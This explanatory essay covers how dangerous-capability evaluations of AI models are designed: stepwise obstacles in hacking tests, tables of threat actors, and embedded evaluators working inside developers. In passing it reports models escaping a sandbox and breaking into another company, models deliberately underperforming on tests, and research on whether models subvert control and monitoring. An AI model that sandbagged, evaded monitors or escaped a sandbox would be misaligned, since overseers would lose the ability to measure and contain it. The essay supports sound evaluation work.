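Multiple scaffolds and large budgets mostly address underestimates. To correct overestimates, evaluators can start with an easy version of an attack and add realistic obstacles in steps. Suppose a model breaks into a simulated network in 80% of runs when it starts with a working login. The rate falls to 64% without the login, and to 56% when the network also has better security controls. Adding a defender who watches for intruders cuts it to 14%, which means the defender stops three-quarters of the attacks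 that would otherwise have succeeded.

With a stepwise test, organisations can see which defence is worth paying for, and the developer can see which real targets resemble the conditions in which its model succeeds. A single hard test can't give this information. If a model does worse on Zero Energy than on The Last Ones, for example, the reason could be the stronger controls or the lack of a planted route.

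The order of the steps can affect the result. A model that has to break in without a login creates more detectable activity, so a defender might catch it more often than one that starts inside. Evaluators can check for this by also testing each obstacle alone. With three obstacles, this requires six conditions, compared with four for the simple sequence and eight for every combination.

Measuring the effect of small steps takes many runs. With 50 runs per condition, the fall from 64% to 56% has a standard error of about 10 points, so it could easily be luck. With 500 runs per condition, the standard error is about 3 points. The method also fails if the model rarely succeeds in the easy version, because its success rate then has little room to fall.

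The case for adding defenders to evaluations is fairly strong, since Irregular found GPT-6 Astra much weaker at evasion than at breaking in. The main difficulty is building a defender that behaves the same way in every run, because human defenders get tired and learn as they repeat the test.

### One test, three attackers

Evaluators can combine these designs by choosing the set-up and obstacles to match a named threat actor. The UK AI Security Institute notes that malicious actors differ in their ability to use elicitation techniques, their expertise in writing good prompts and judging the answers, and the computing power they can afford. Evaluators can adjust the test for each of these differences.

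In an invented example, a developer tests whether its model can reach the backup server of a simulated company. The model succeeds in 60% of runs with safeguards off, a tuned scaffold, a large budget and no defender. The developer's pass mark is 50%. The developer then repeats the test under conditions that represent three attackers, and estimates how each would do without the model. "Targets" is the number of similar companies the attacker can try, and the calculation treats the attempts as independent.

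| Attacker | Model and scaffold | Defender | Targets | Success per target without → with model | At least one success without → with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Public version, plain scaffold, prompts written by novices | None | 10 | 0.1% → 1% | 1% → 10% |
| Criminal group | Safeguards bypassed, public scaffold | Reads alarms the next morning | 20 | 10% → 12% | 88% → 92% |
| State agency | Stolen weights, fine-tuned, custom scaffold | Responds within minutes | 1 | 18% → 20% | 18% → 20% |

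The single score of 60% shows only that the model has crossed the threshold. If the developer had tested only the public version in a plain scaffold, it would have measured 1% and concluded that the model was safe. In the table, the novice has the lowest success rate but gains the most from the model, both in percentage points and in proportion. The criminal group is the most likely to succeed, but would probably have succeeded without the model. So the most useful safeguards against this harm are those on the public service, such as refusals and account monitoring. The developer would have no reason to prefer these to tighter protection of the weights if it had only the 60% score.

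That conclusion could change if the damage differs between attackers. A state agency that disables a power station may cause more harm than many novices who each hit a small firm. The developer would then also need to estimate the damage per success and the number of such attackers.

The lowest success rates are the hardest to measure. If the model succeeds in 10 of 1,000 runs, the true rate is probably between about 0.5% and 1.8%, and at $10 a run the test costs $10,000. But measuring a 0.1% success rate among novices without the model would take thousands of volunteers. Evaluators would have to estimate that rate from separate trials of each stage of the attack, or check whether the decision changes across a range of plausible rates.

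### Repeating the tests

Results also go out of date as scaffolds improve, even if the model stays the same. METR designed the assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report* to be repeated periodically and to cover whole companies, so that it doesn't depend on when a company releases a model.

Including an older model in each new round would show how much of any improvement came from the scaffold and how much from the model. Suppose last year's model scored 30% in last year's scaffold. On the same tasks in this year's scaffold, it scores 42% and this year's model scores 55%. Of the 25-point gain, 12 points came from the scaffold and 13 from the model. The 12 points also show how much last year's test underestimated the older model. Developers need this kind of evidence to set a safety margin. The comparison requires one extra set of runs, as long as the developer keeps the old model available and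 the evaluator keeps the old tasks private.

### What official texts require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most demanding official rules on elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute, Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation matched to likely misusers and the setting of use, and methods that minimise deception by the model during tests. Suitable measures include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and changing the amount of computation, rate limits, scaffolds and tools.

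The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes evaluations as integral throughout a model's life. It says appropriate measures will often have to meet the state of the art, "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" by something less advanced. That exception should save effort on weak models. But a developer would be reasoning in a circle if it used weak elicitation to rule out the risk and then cited the result as a reason not to use stronger elicitation.

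A sample framework by METR (2025), based partly on the code, adds internal and external validity, reproducibility and safety margins to what a developer should provide for. The code's standard is "state of the art", so a scaffold that met it in 2025 may not meet it now. The requirement to match misusers' capabilities comes close to requiring a table of actors and conditions.

US requirements are looser, since NIST's guidance on automated benchmark tests is voluntary and no federal law sets a comparable standard for elicitation. The United States belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), recommends running elicitation experiments during the design stage, before writing the evaluation code. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence deals more with who does the testing than with how they do it. Signatories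 pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

Some binding rules also cover outside evaluators and auditors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a provision of the EU code that requires signatories to ensure that qualified independent evaluators conduct model evaluations. It also describes an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The auditor checks compliance with the law, not whether a better scaffold would have raised a score.

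### What embedded evaluators can check

Most outside evaluators have had access to the model only through an external interface, often shortly before release. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access to its systems, staff and documents. They could find out whether the published score came from the developer's best scaffold, whether staff had left out better results, and which version of the model was tested. They could also read the model's raw reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming.

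The first two exercises were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had escaped a sandbox and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

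Since October, Anthropic has given a METR team what it calls employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The work focuses mostly on alignment, safeguards and monitoring. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months examining, among other things, whether training gives models a reason to subvert control and whether tests can elicit such behaviour. The second question concerns what a model tends to do more than what it can do. These arrangements don't guarantee that anyone will check a developer's tests of hacking or biology in the same depth.

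Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually clear terms for its six weeks of access to OpenAI, which begin in early December. Its staff will see raw reasoning, many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs, and at least one internal model. They can ask for more, and will publish what they asked for and what OpenAI refused. But OpenAI must approve the staff and can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. The public might therefore learn least about the most capable models, where under-elicitation matters more, because those may be internal-only. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says this isn't "employee-level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as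 much more restrictive than OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

Even full access would leave other problems. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out five conditions for credible work:

- The evaluators are independent and keep editorial control.
- Developers bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them disagree in public.
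- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms, subject only to narrow and temporary redactions.
- Developers can't retaliate against them for unwelcome results, and their funding is safe if they report some.
- They get the same access as senior staff who do comparable work.

Only the last of these is about access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, likewise stresses expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims.

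That proposal requires developers to make claims precise enough to test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies rarely do, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to escape human control. Capability claims should be easier to check than claims about a model's intentions. An evaluator with access could test within days a claim such as "our model succeeds in fewer than 5% of runs with this scaffold, this budget and this defender", whereas "our model can't complete this attack" is too vague.

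### Objections to the more careful designs

The most immediate objection is that these designs take too much time and money. A developer that releases a model every few weeks can't spend a month on elicitation for each danger, and small outside groups have less money and fewer staff. But evaluators can avoid much of the work. Long runs yield budget curves with almost no extra effort, and a table of attackers is unnecessary for a model that fails badly in the high condition. Beyond that, an extra condition is worth running only if some plausible result would change the decision. An evaluator who would recommend strict safeguards whether a defender stops 20% or 80% of attacks can leave that test to the people who design network defences.

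Publishing the details could also help attackers. A scaffold that doubles a model's success at hacking is a hacking tool, and a list of prompts that defeat refusals would help anyone who wants to misuse the model. Evaluators can usually publish the kinds of tools, the budget, the number of attempts and the results, and share the code and prompts only with trusted reviewers. But outsiders then can't repeat the test or notice mistakes in it. Developers may also redact more than safety requires. METR had the right to disclose whether its findings about Anthropic depended significantly on redacted material. Such a disclosure at least lets readers judge how much they are taking on trust.

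If evaluators match their tests to different attackers, their results will be harder to compare. Two developers could both report a "criminal group" score while assuming different budgets and defenders. The simplest remedy is for all evaluators to run one common condition, such as a plain ReAct scaffold with a fixed token budget, alongside their own. They can use the common score to track progress and make rough comparisons, and their other scores to inform decisions about danger. A common condition will suit some models better than others, so evaluators should not use the common score to decide which model is more dangerous.

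None of these designs proves that the evaluator reached the ceiling. In its guidelines, METR instead asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough. METR accepts that another team might try 100 strategies and, within a week, find one that produces a large gain. The declaration is much weaker than a claim that nobody could do better, but others can check it. METR suggests asking a second team to try to beat the score, and later comparing the predicted performance with what people actually achieved.
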